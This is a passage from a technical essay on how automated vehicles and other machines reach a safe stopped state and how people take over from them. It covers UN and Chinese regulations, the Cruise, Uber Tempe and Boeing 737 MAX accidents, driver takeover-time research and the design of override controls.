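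BSI changed its definition of a minimal risk condition within a few months. The January 2020 version required a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised" but did not require the vehicle to be stationary. The June 2020 version requires the vehicle to stop, but the risk only has to be reduced. A car stopped in the middle lane of a motorway can therefore be in a minimal risk condition even if it could have reached a safer place.

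The United Nations rules on automated driving systems call it a mitigated risk condition, which is a more accurate name. The UN's vehicle forum adopted the regulation on 24 June 2026, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), but that did not bring it into force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft, provisionally numbered 185, to the countries in the agreement on 30 July. The regulation counts as adopted, and enters into force, unless more than a fifth of those countries object within six months, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

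According to the drafting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulation relies less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety case (a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough), safety management and monitoring of cars in use. It distinguishes between features that rely on a person to take over and features that do not. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a vendor's summary of the parallel global rules, says that if that person is unavailable or does not respond, the car must move to a mitigated risk condition on its own. Under the older UN rules for automated lane keeping, the person first gets a takeover request lasting at least ten seconds.

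The regulation sets out when a car must seek this condition but not where it should stop. Under proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should be fully stopped with the parking brake on. The options include stopping in the lane or on the shoulder, leaving the highway, and driving to the nearest parking spot.

This flexibility is reasonable, since the best place to stop depends on the road and the fault, but a bad choice may go unrecorded. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on what manufacturers must report, argues that the regulation does not require a report when a car reaches the condition in an unsafe location, or when conflicts occur on the way there. In July 2026 the drafting group removed the passage on stop location from its guidance on failures to reach the condition. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the group deferred the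 question of how to treat stopped cars whose location contributes to a collision. Until the rules settle this, regulators may learn about badly placed stops mainly from crashes.

### In the lane, at the roadside or onward

A car that has to end its trip can stop in its lane, pull over, or continue slowly to a better place. BSI recommends in its guide *Flex 1888* that engineers choose the manoeuvre and the end state together, so that their combined risk is as low as possible. A simple version of that sum is

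$$R = R_{\text{move}} + h\,T,$$

where $R_{\text{move}}$ is the probability of a crash on the way to the stopping place, $h$ is the crash rate once the car is standing there, and $T$ is the time until somebody removes it.

| | Stop in lane | Pull over | Continue slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing needed | The car's own lane ahead | Ahead, beside and behind, and a free space at the roadside | Ahead, for the whole remaining distance |
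| Suitable roads | Slow or nearly empty | Fast or busy, with a shoulder | Roads with no safe place to stop nearby |
| Main danger | Another vehicle hits the car from behind | The car hits something on its way across | The fault gets worse, or faster traffic catches up |

How much the answer depends on the road can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose 1,000 vehicles an hour use a motorway lane and a car that stops there takes half an hour to recover, so 500 vehicles approach it. If one driver in 10,000 fails to avoid it, the risk of a crash is about 5 percent. If a car on the shoulder is a hundred times less likely to be hit, and changing lanes with working sensors adds a risk of 0.1 percent, the total risk of pulling over is 0.15 percent.

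On the campus road, perhaps five vehicles would approach slowly in the same half hour. If one driver in 100,000 fails to avoid the bus, stopping in the lane carries a risk of 0.005 percent. Pulling over would then be more dangerous, unless the manoeuvre is much safer at low speed.

Speed matters so much because other drivers need distance to stop. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a driver travelling at 8 metres per second can stop in about 17 metres, but at 30 metres per second the same driver needs 120 metres. If a bend hides the stopped car until the faster driver is 100 metres away, the driver will hit it at 56 km/h.

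The motorway result changes if the car has lost its side sensors. At 25 metres per second, 1,000 vehicles an hour are on average 90 metres apart. If the car needs a 30-metre gap and moves across without checking for one, the chance that another vehicle is in the way is about 28 percent. If one in five of these conflicts leads to a crash, the risk of crashing while pulling over is nearly 6 percent, no better than staying in the lane. The choice of safe state can therefore depend as much on which sensors still work as on the type of road.

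A car that continues has to be able to stop within the distance it can still see, so its speed must satisfy

$$v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le s,$$

where $s$ is the remaining sensor range and $t_r$ is the delay before the brakes act. With a range of 20 metres, a delay of half a second and the same braking as before, the limit is 12.8 metres per second, or 46 km/h. Reaching an exit 2 kilometres away would take about two and a half minutes. If the impaired controller fails dangerously once in 50 hours, that adds a risk of only 0.09 percent, but nobody is likely to have measured the failure rate for that particular fault. A car at 46 km/h among others at 90 km/h is also an obstacle, even if a less serious one than a stationary car.

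### A pullover with a person under the car

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but struck her, ran over her and stopped. It then began to pull over and dragged her about six metres, at up to 12 km/h, before it stopped again with her underneath.

Cruise's lawyers commissioned a technical report from the engineering firm Exponent, published in January 2024. It found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was meant to clear the road. If the software had correctly identified a frontal collision, the car would have stayed where it was. The woman's legs remained visible to one of the car's cameras, but the software did not track them as belonging to a person. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver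 would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.

The motors, steering and brakes worked, and the car carried out a manoeuvre that would have been suitable after a minor scrape. It may have reached a minimal risk condition by BSI's definition, since it ended up stable and stopped. But it should not have moved at all while the woman's location was unknown.

Pulling over with a person under the car was likely to do far more harm than staying in the lane unnecessarily. Suppose that staying in the lane carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of a second crash as serious as dragging a person. Pulling over would then be justified only if the car could be more than 99.9 percent sure that nobody was underneath, even if it carried no other risk. A collision classifier is unlikely to justify that much confidence after an impact on a city street, where the car may have hit a pedestrian. In November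 2023 Cruise recalled its cars to change how they respond after a collision.

A standard for the manoeuvre alone would not have prevented the Cruise incident, because the car's error was in the decision to begin the manoeuvre. BSI lists a planned standard on minimal risk manoeuvres that covers a car's behaviour from the start of the manoeuvre to the final state, but excludes the detection of failures and the decision to begin.

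### A fleet that stops at once

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan, some of them in fast traffic, where standing still was itself dangerous. A power cut in San Francisco has also brought robotaxis to a standstill. The Cruise car failed in the opposite way, by moving when it should have stayed where it was.

Whether stopping there was a mistake depends on what the cars could still do. A car that can no longer see the neighbouring lanes may have no better option than to brake in its own lane. But if a car has lost only its connection to a central service and its cameras and scanners still work, it can usually pull over instead. A rule that makes it stop immediately in its lane removes that option for no benefit.

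A stop that is acceptable for one car may be unacceptable for 100. The value of $T$ in the formula above holds only if a recovery crew is free. If there are ten crews and each needs half an hour per car, a single stranded car is cleared in 30 minutes. With 100 stranded cars, the last ones are cleared after five hours and the average is 2 hours 45 minutes, so each car is exposed to traffic for 5.5 times as long on average. A manufacturer that assesses the safe state one car at a time will miss this increase.

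China published a mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, four months later, on 30 July. It will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a car with a Level 3 system, which relies on a person to take over, must be able to change lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes it unsafe to reach the roadside. The standard also covers Level 4 systems, including robotaxis, which have no such person on board.

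Work on the standard was under way before the cars stopped in Wuhan. China's representative had described the planned national rules to a UN working party in January, more than two months earlier.

### Choosing by what the machine can still measure

These cases suggest a rule: the machine should choose the safest final state that it can reach using only measurements it can still trust. For a car, the rule can take the form of a series of checks, in this order:

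1. If the car has hit something and cannot establish that nobody is under it or touching it, it brakes to a stop and stays there.
2. If it can no longer see the road ahead, it brakes along the part of its lane that it last measured as clear.
3. If it can see ahead but not to the side, it stays in its lane. On a slow road it stops there, and on a fast one it may continue at a speed that its remaining range allows, provided that a better place is close.
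4. If it can see all round, it pulls over or drives to a parking space, and stops in the lane only where traffic is slow and light.

The second check works only if the car stored a plan while its cameras still worked, such as the one Black-Box Simplex keeps. At 25 metres per second, braking takes 52 metres and just over four seconds, and a car that has just lost its cameras can't plan a path for that distance. The stored plan also becomes outdated quickly, since a car from the next lane may move into the space during those four seconds.

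For machines that are unstable without active control, the choice of safe state has to depend partly on how much control that state requires. A drone on the ground and a kneeling robot need none, while a hovering drone and a standing robot depend on the controller that may be failing. The drone should therefore land while it can still measure its height, and the robot should kneel while it can still balance. Waiting for a more certain diagnosis may leave too little time for either.

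The machine also has to determine which of its measurements are reliable, which is difficult. The Cruise software had a definite but wrong classification of the collision. A sensible precaution is to require stronger evidence for conclusions that permit more movement. For example, the car could pull over after a collision only if the collision classifier and a separate sensor under the body both indicate that nobody is there. If the two disagree, the car would stay where it is until a person has checked.

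## How quickly and how well people take over

Some machines alert a person to take control before trying to reach a safe state on their own. Others give no warning, so the person must notice the failure. Both arrangements work only if the person takes over in time and then controls the machine well enough to prevent the harm.

### The steps of a takeover

If a warning sounds while the attendant on the shuttle bus is reading a message, she has to notice the sound, look at the road, understand what is wrong, decide what to do, act, and then stabilise the bus. These steps partly overlap, since she can move a hand towards the wheel while still searching the road. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, cite an experiment in which moving the arms back to a driving position took longer than perceiving and processing the warning.

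Let $t_{\text{last}}$ be the time from the moment the hazard becomes visible to the last moment at which an action can still prevent the harm. The takeover succeeds only if

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{warn}} + t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{look}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{last}}.$$

The machine accounts for the first two terms and the person for the rest. Stabilising comes after the first action, so it does not count against the limit if the person only has to brake in a straight line. If the person has to steer round an obstacle, the vehicle must be under control before it gets there, so the time to stabilise also belongs on the left-hand side.

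The car in the earlier braking example travels at 30 metres per second and needs 75 metres to stop. If an obstacle becomes visible at 150 metres, $t_{\text{last}}$ is 2.5 seconds. Detection and warning might take 0.7 seconds, which leaves the driver 1.8 seconds from the start of the warning to full braking. A driver who is already watching the road may see the obstacle without the warning and have up to 2.5 seconds.

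### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They defined takeover time as the time from the warning, or from the critical event, to the driver's first intervention. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and their mean was 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which the warning was a 60-second countdown, so the drivers had no reason to hurry.

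The researchers also built a statistical model that estimates how much each circumstance matters. In its baseline case, the situation is urgent, the warning is a sound, and the driver is looking away from the road at something they aren't holding. Each of the other rows below changes one circumstance. The last column applies the estimate to the example car, assuming that detection and warning take 0.7 seconds and that the car brakes fully from the moment the driver intervenes.

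| Circumstance | Estimated average takeover time | Speed at the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 s | 40 km/h |
| Partly automated car, whose driver has to watch the road | 1.62 s | Stops in time |
| Warning also vibrates | 1.80 s | Only just stops |
| No visual task | 1.95 s | 26 km/h |
| Other road users to take into account | 2.58 s | 60 km/h |
| Warning without sound | 2.66 s | 63 km/h |
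| Phone or other device in the hand | 2.71 s | 65 km/h |

Age had no clear effect on takeover times. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these times may depend more on motivation than on biological limits, and that older drivers may take over promptly out of caution.

Average takeover times are a poor guide to safety, because a driver who takes over in one second cannot make up for another who needs five. Suppose takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a mean of 2.25 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.8 seconds. Only about a third of drivers would then act within 1.8 seconds. For 99 percent to act in time, they would need 4.7 seconds, and the car would have to detect the obstacle from nearly 240 metres away. Even this distribution excludes drivers who have fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues warn that such extreme cases may cause the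 accidents, and say that their results cannot show how much time is safe.

Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time. In experiments that compared a short time allowance with a long one, the longer allowance added 1.35 seconds to the average takeover. Takeover times vary much more when there is no emergency. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied these unhurried takeovers in simulated driving at 70 mph. According to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, their 26 drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, during which a car at that speed travels between 59 and about 800 metres. Drivers who were busy with another task responded more slowly, and their times varied more.

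The 25.7-second figure is better suited to deciding how early to begin a routine handover, such as the one before a motorway exit, and should not be taken as the time a driver would need in an emergency. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports the researchers' advice that designers consider the whole range of times, not just the average.

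### First touch and regained control

The studies measure when a driver first acts, which may be well before the driver has control. One common criterion counts a takeover as complete once the driver turns the wheel by 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal by 10 percent. Suppose the driver of the example car touches the brake exactly 75 metres from the obstacle, but slows at only 2 metres per second squared for the first second before braking fully. The takeover was in time by the usual measure, but the car hits the obstacle at 55 km/h.

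A quick response can be a bad sign. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers under time pressure or mental load reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. They also describe two earlier reviews of how much time drivers need to take over. One treated anything under 7 seconds as too short for a fully distracted driver, and the other treated 10 seconds as adequate.

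Almost all of this evidence comes from simulators. Only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car. People may feel less at risk in a simulator and so respond less urgently than they would on a road, which would make the measured times too long. Other features of the experiments make the measured times too short. Participants know they are in a takeover study, and in 92 of the studies each participant took part in several conditions. Drivers took over about a second faster the second time than the first. Some studies also left out drivers who never reacted, although those drivers matter most for safety.

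It is hard to say which errors are larger. The direction of the effects is more reliable than the exact times, so it is fairly safe to conclude that holding a phone delays a takeover, but not that it delays one by 0.56 seconds. The effect of practice is particularly relevant when a controller rarely fails. If it fails once in 100,000 hours and an attendant works 1,500 hours a year, she will meet a real failure about once in 67 years, so almost everyone who has to take over will be doing it for the first time.

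### Losing vigilance and skill

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, explains why the people who supervise automatic systems are badly placed to step in when those systems fail. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to check a system that the company installed because it does the job better than a person, and take over in the most difficult situations.

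Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments from around 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Companies sometimes require operators to write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller can also hide a worsening fault by compensating for it. If a tyre on the bus slowly loses air, the controller may steer a little more each minute, and the attendant will see the bus run straight until the controller can no longer correct for it.

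The operator's skill declines too. Bainbridge describes studies in which experienced plant operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones made it swing above and below the target. An experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may become inexperienced again. After taking over, such an operator cannot easily tell whether a strange response comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. The fault is also likely to require unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill than in normal work.

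People who take over also need time to understand the current situation. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A driver who looks up from a phone has a second or two to work out what is happening on the road.

Bainbridge's evidence on skill came from industrial plants, and a car is easier to control than a chemical process. Most drivers also stay in practice by driving other cars. Loss of skill will probably matter more once people have little experience of driving by hand, or for machines such as aircraft and humanoids, which few people could ever control well. Loss of vigilance is a problem with all of these systems.

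Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or training them in simulators. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies instead of fixed responses. Operators of the most successful automatic systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice at work. Bainbridge thought that failures that develop within a few seconds require a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

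### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo SUV with an automated driving system, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator was in the car to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data and a camera that faced the operator, in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

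| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software labels her a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Labels her an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
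| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle, at first stationary and then travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Labels her an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Labels her a bicycle in the car's path, finds that it can no longer steer round her, and begins a one-second pause | Looking down |
| About 1 | Pause continues | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Pause ends, a warning sounds, and the software plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
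| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Car hits the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h) | |
| 0.7 after impact | | Brakes |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it changed her label, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's path.

Uber had added the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator was supposed to take over during the pause, but the software did not warn her when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound a warning and slow the car gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

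By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was 22 metres from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency. Police tests showed that the car could brake at 0.92 g, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had acted at once. But Uber limited the software to braking at 7 metres per second squared and to building up to that gradually. If the software had braked within those limits as soon as it recognised the emergency, the car would still have hit the woman at about 35 mph.

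Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three, though Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

The warning came 5.4 seconds after the first detection and only 0.2 seconds before impact. Nobody could have completed a takeover in that time, so the operator had to notice the danger unaided. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to begin responding. The lower figure assumes that the operator would have seen the woman only after the car left a curve, 3.9 seconds before impact. The estimate appears to subtract the 2.1 seconds the car would have needed to stop, but a braking car covers only half as much ground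 in that time as one that keeps its speed, so the operator would probably have had about a second more.

The car's safety operator was looking towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads that evening, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. She had completed three weeks of training and had driven the same loop 73 times in automated mode.

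The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency (inadequate monitoring of a system that seems to work well). About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. The cars had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. The company already knew of the problem, having caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018.

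Streaming a show is a choice, unlike the involuntary lapses in vigilance experiments. The NTSB calls it both deliberate distraction and a typical effect of complacency. Both descriptions seem fair, since a job in which almost nothing happens makes lapses likely and other entertainment tempting. A company that relies on people in such a job has to expect lapses as well as deliberate distraction.

### Ten seconds' notice

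The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping, gives the driver a very different role. *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, describes these systems as among the first on the market that let a driver safely hand over control. The regulation applies on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and separate the two directions of traffic. The original version limited the systems to 60 km/h, and the amended version allows 130 km/h. The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record (2020).

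While the system is active, it performs the whole driving task, and the driver may do other things. When the driver has to take over again, the system issues a transition demand, the regulation's name for a takeover request. It may do this for a planned event, such as a motorway exit, or an unplanned one, such as road works, bad weather or missing lane markings. Any built-in screen the driver is using for something else must switch off at that moment. The car must also help the driver resume control, for example by clearing the windscreen or turning on the lights.

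The driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request. If the driver does not take over, the car stops itself in what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre. The driver may also override the system at any time.

The regulation requires the car itself to make an emergency manoeuvre if avoiding an imminent collision would require braking at 5 metres per second squared or more. The example car needs to brake at 6 metres per second squared, so it would have to act without waiting for its driver. In Tempe, by contrast, Uber's system left the driver to handle the hazards that allowed the least time to react.

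Ten seconds is consistent with the more cautious of the two reviews that Zhang and colleagues describe. The slowest of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers took longer, but those drivers had no reason to hurry. The rule also does not depend on every driver being fast, because the car stops by itself if nobody responds.

A ten-second handover depends more heavily on the car, which has to keep driving competently until the driver takes over or the minimum risk manoeuvre ends. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in that time. This is easy when the handover is for a motorway exit on the map, but a learned controller that can no longer drive competently may crash before the ten seconds are up. The regulation therefore lets the car begin the minimum risk manoeuvre without waiting for the driver to respond after a severe failure, such as a failed control unit or a loss of braking. But a network that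 mistakes fresh tar for the lane has no failed component, so the car may not issue a transition demand. Protection then depends on a runtime monitor that detects the problem or on a driver who happens to look up.

### Drivers who have to keep watching

Many cars now have Level 2 automation, which means they steer, brake and accelerate on their own but require the driver to watch the road all the time. The United Nations regulates these systems separately, as driver control assistance systems, because they perform only parts of the driving task. The driver isn't guaranteed ten seconds to take over and may get no warning.

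In the simulator studies, Level 2 drivers were the fastest of the groups in the table above, at 1.62 seconds. On the road, they have months of uneventful driving behind them, and their attention can lapse. The NTSB found that driver inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018, both involving Teslas using Autopilot. After Williston, it recommended that six manufacturers find better ways to measure whether drivers are paying attention and to alert them if they are not.

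In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen Autopilot's checks and warnings for inattentive drivers. The following April, after further crashes in cars with the new software, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the changes were enough. These cases show that inattention recurs with systems of this kind, but we would need to compare crash rates for similar drivers on similar roads to know whether the systems cause more crashes than they prevent.

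Driver monitoring is meant to keep the driver's attention from lapsing. The simplest version measures force on the steering wheel, which shows only that a hand is on it. A camera that follows the driver's eyes is more informative. Lane-keeping systems under Regulation 157 must also check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over, even though the driver need not watch the road.

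The benefit of monitoring the operator depends on how soon the alarm sounds. In Tempe, the operator looked down 6 seconds before impact. If an alarm had sounded after 2 seconds and she had looked up half a second later, she would have had 3.5 seconds left before impact and, by the NTSB's figures, about 1.5 seconds to begin braking. An alarm after 3 seconds would have left her only half a second to begin braking, by the same figures. But a shorter delay will cause more false alarms, for example when drivers glance at a mirror or a road sign.

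A camera can show where a driver is looking but not whether the driver has understood the scene. Someone can stare at the road while thinking of something else, much as Bainbridge's operators could copy numbers without noticing them. Monitoring mainly saves the time needed to look at the road. It saves less of the time needed to understand the scene and decide what to do, and it doesn't improve the driver's skill.

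### When a person makes a good backup

The evidence against using people as last-second backups is strong. In urgent situations, they usually need about two seconds to take over, even in a simulator, and the slowest need far more. They also watch a controller less attentively the better it is. The NTSB summarized the research as showing that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures.

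The same investigation also contains evidence in favour of human supervisors. About 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, Uber's system warned the same operator that it was disengaging, and she took manual control 3 seconds later. The timely warning probably explains why she responded better than she did before the crash, though nothing suggests that the earlier event was dangerous. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times with software that could not anticipate people crossing away from a crosswalk, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such people. Some operators presumably braked in time, but the report does not count these interventions, so how much they contributed to safety is unknown.

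Another of Uber's operators hit a parked car after steering away from an oncoming vehicle that had entered the lane. The takeover was imperfect, but it may well have prevented a much worse crash. Records of such cases are likely to be incomplete, because there is no crash to investigate when a supervisor brakes early enough to avoid one.

A simple calculation can reconcile much of this evidence. Suppose a supervisor prevents 90 percent of crashes when attentive and 10 percent when looking away. A supervisor who looks away 34 percent of the time, as the operator in Tempe did, prevents about 63 percent of crashes, reducing them by a factor of 2.7. If monitoring and a second crew member cut the time spent looking away to 5 percent, the supervisor prevents about 86 percent, a reduction by a factor of 7. Both kinds of supervision are worth having, but even a supervisor who never looked away could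 not reduce crashes by more than a factor of 10, so a controller that fails often remains dangerous even with a good supervisor.

These figures apply only if the supervisor has enough time. Bainbridge considered manual shutdown usable for a plant that can run safely for several minutes while an operator works out what is wrong. In a car seconds from a collision, automatic braking should act first, and the person's intervention should supplement it.

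Engineers can also give people more time by limiting the machine's speed. When Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, it put two people in each car, monitored their attention in real time, left Volvo's emergency braking switched on and drove no faster than 25 mph. In Tempe, the car came out of the curve 74 metres from the point of impact. An attentive operator then had about 2.7 seconds to begin full braking at 44 mph, but would have had 6 seconds at 25 mph.

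## Designing and testing the override control

An attentive operator with six seconds to spare still cannot stop a machine if the override control does not work. Suppose the attendant on the shuttle bus sees the wall in time and presses the red button. The bus will keep moving if the button only sends a message to the computer that runs the learned controller and that computer has frozen.

### What the control has to do

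The signal from the person to the brakes should not pass through the learned controller or its computer. On the bus, the button could cut the power to a valve that holds the emergency brakes off. Pressing it would apply the brakes whatever the software was doing, and a broken wire would also stop the bus instead of leaving it without an emergency brake. Engineers can test a button, a wire and a valve thoroughly, and they don't have to retest them each time somebody retrains the network.

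The machine also needs a fixed rule for conflicting commands. If the attendant steers 10 degrees right while the controller steers 10 degrees left, a bus that averages the two commands goes straight, which may be the worst choice. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) argues that people are responsible for what an automated system does and must therefore be able to take full control of it.

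*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes an autonomous boat that gives a person this priority. When the boat's monitor raises an alarm, a vision-language model picks one cautious manoeuvre from a pre-approved set or holds the boat in position, and the operator can take over at any moment with a joystick. The researchers designed this around a draft code from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which required navigation automation to be "capable of being overridden at all times". Under the final version, crews should be able to intervene or override the system if required, according to Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships*. The code took effect for cargo ships on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). A mandatory version is due to enter into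 force in 2032.

Giving people absolute priority is risky, because people make mistakes too. An attendant who stumbles against the wheel could steer a bus into a parked car when the controller was driving perfectly well. For a vehicle on the ground, a reasonable compromise is to obey any command to brake at once, but to let a person steer or accelerate only while squeezing a switch. The switch should be on the rim of the wheel, where the person's hands go anyway, so that squeezing it takes almost no extra time.

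Everyone involved has to know whether a person or the software is in control. Suppose the attendant brushes the wheel and the software silently passes control to her. She believes the bus is still steering itself, and after three seconds it has travelled 24 metres with nobody steering. A lamp or a sound can prevent this, but only if it indicates whose commands are reaching the motors. A lamp that indicates the last requested mode will be wrong whenever the switch has failed.

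The attendant also needs to be strong enough to overpower the steering motor. If the motor holds a wheel 40 centimetres across with a torque of 20 newton-metres, she has to pull on the rim with a force of 100 newtons, about the weight of 10 kilograms. At 60 newton-metres she needs 300 newtons, which many people could not apply quickly. The engineers can limit the motor's torque or fit a clutch that disconnects it.

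Finally, the learned controller should not take command again until the person agrees. Otherwise, the bus may resume following the fresh tar as soon as the attendant relaxes her grip. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) includes this rule in a mathematical model of shared control. The person can take control without the machine's agreement, but the machine regains it only if both agree. The rule makes sense for a learned controller but not for every verified backup. Auto GCAS, for example, has to act without consent because the F-16's pilot may be unconscious.

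### Taking over without a jolt

A change of command can itself cause an accident if the new controller starts from a very different command. Many conventional controllers add a term for the present error $e$ to a running total of past errors:

$$u = K_p\,e + I, \qquad I = K_i\int e\,dt.$$

The total $I$, the integral, removes errors that persist. On a hill, for example, it grows until the motor pushes hard enough to hold the set speed. But if the controller is running while another one drives the machine, its integral keeps growing without affecting the machine.

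Suppose the bus has a simple backup that keeps it at 8 metres per second until the attendant is ready to drive. The learned controller has been driving at 7.5 metres per second for 40 seconds, so the backup has recorded an error of 0.5 metres per second throughout. With $K_p = 1$ and $K_i = 0.2$, its integral term has reached $0.2 \times 0.5 \times 40 = 4$. The road is level, and the learned controller's last command was zero. If the backup now takes over, it commands $0.5 + 4 = 4.5$ metres per second squared, and the sudden acceleration could throw a standing passenger to the floor.

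To avoid the jolt, the incoming controller starts from the outgoing command. At the moment of transfer, the software discards the old integral and sets

$$I = u_{\text{out}} - K_p\,e,$$

which here is $0 - 0.5 = -0.5$. The backup's first command is then zero, and it rises by only 0.1 metres per second squared in each second at first. Resetting the integral to zero would be simpler, but it does not match the outgoing command. On a hill where the bus needs a command of 1 just to hold its speed, the backup would start at 0.5 and the bus would slow down.

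| Integral at the moment of transfer | First command on a level road (last command 0) | First command on the hill (last command 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Reset to zero | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reset to match the last command | 0 | 1 |

Taking over with a joystick can cause the same kind of jolt. If the learned controller has the wheels turned 10 degrees in a bend and the joystick is centred, an immediate switch straightens the wheels mid-bend. A motorised joystick that moves with the controller's commands would already be in the right position when the person grasps it, as would an ordinary steering wheel that is still mechanically connected to the front wheels.

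An emergency stop should skip the matching step, because the command it replaces is dangerous and should end at once. The car in the earlier braking example needs 75 metres to stop if it brakes fully at once, but almost 90 metres if the software takes one second to build up to full braking. Engineers should use smooth transfer only when there is time for it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Hand-written software can defeat an override as thoroughly as a neural network can. The Boeing 737 MAX had a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the nose seemed too high. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Fortune (2020) reports that in both crashes a single failed sensor triggered MCAS, which pushed the nose down repeatedly.

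The pilots could counter each push with electric trim switches on the control column, which tilted the tail back. But MCAS could start again about five seconds after they released the switches. Their correction did not keep MCAS off, so they had to repeat it each time MCAS activated.

They also had little chance of knowing which system they were trying to override. Boeing rejected an indicator light for MCAS, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report*, and Good Morning America reports that the pilot manual did not mention the system. Investigators found that multiple alarms and alerts bombarded both crews. Courthouse News reports that federal guidelines assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2012, during development, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and concluded that such a delay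 could be catastrophic.

Pilots could stop MCAS with two switches that cut power to the motor that tilted the tail. The switches also disabled the pilots' own electric trim, so they could then tilt the tail only by turning a wheel beside their seats, which moved it through cables. The force on the tail grows roughly with the square of the airspeed, so it about doubles between 250 and 350 knots. Pulling back on the control column to keep the nose up adds to the load on the mechanism. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the crew used the switches, but the first officer could not move the tail with the wheel. The crew then appear to have restored the electric power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

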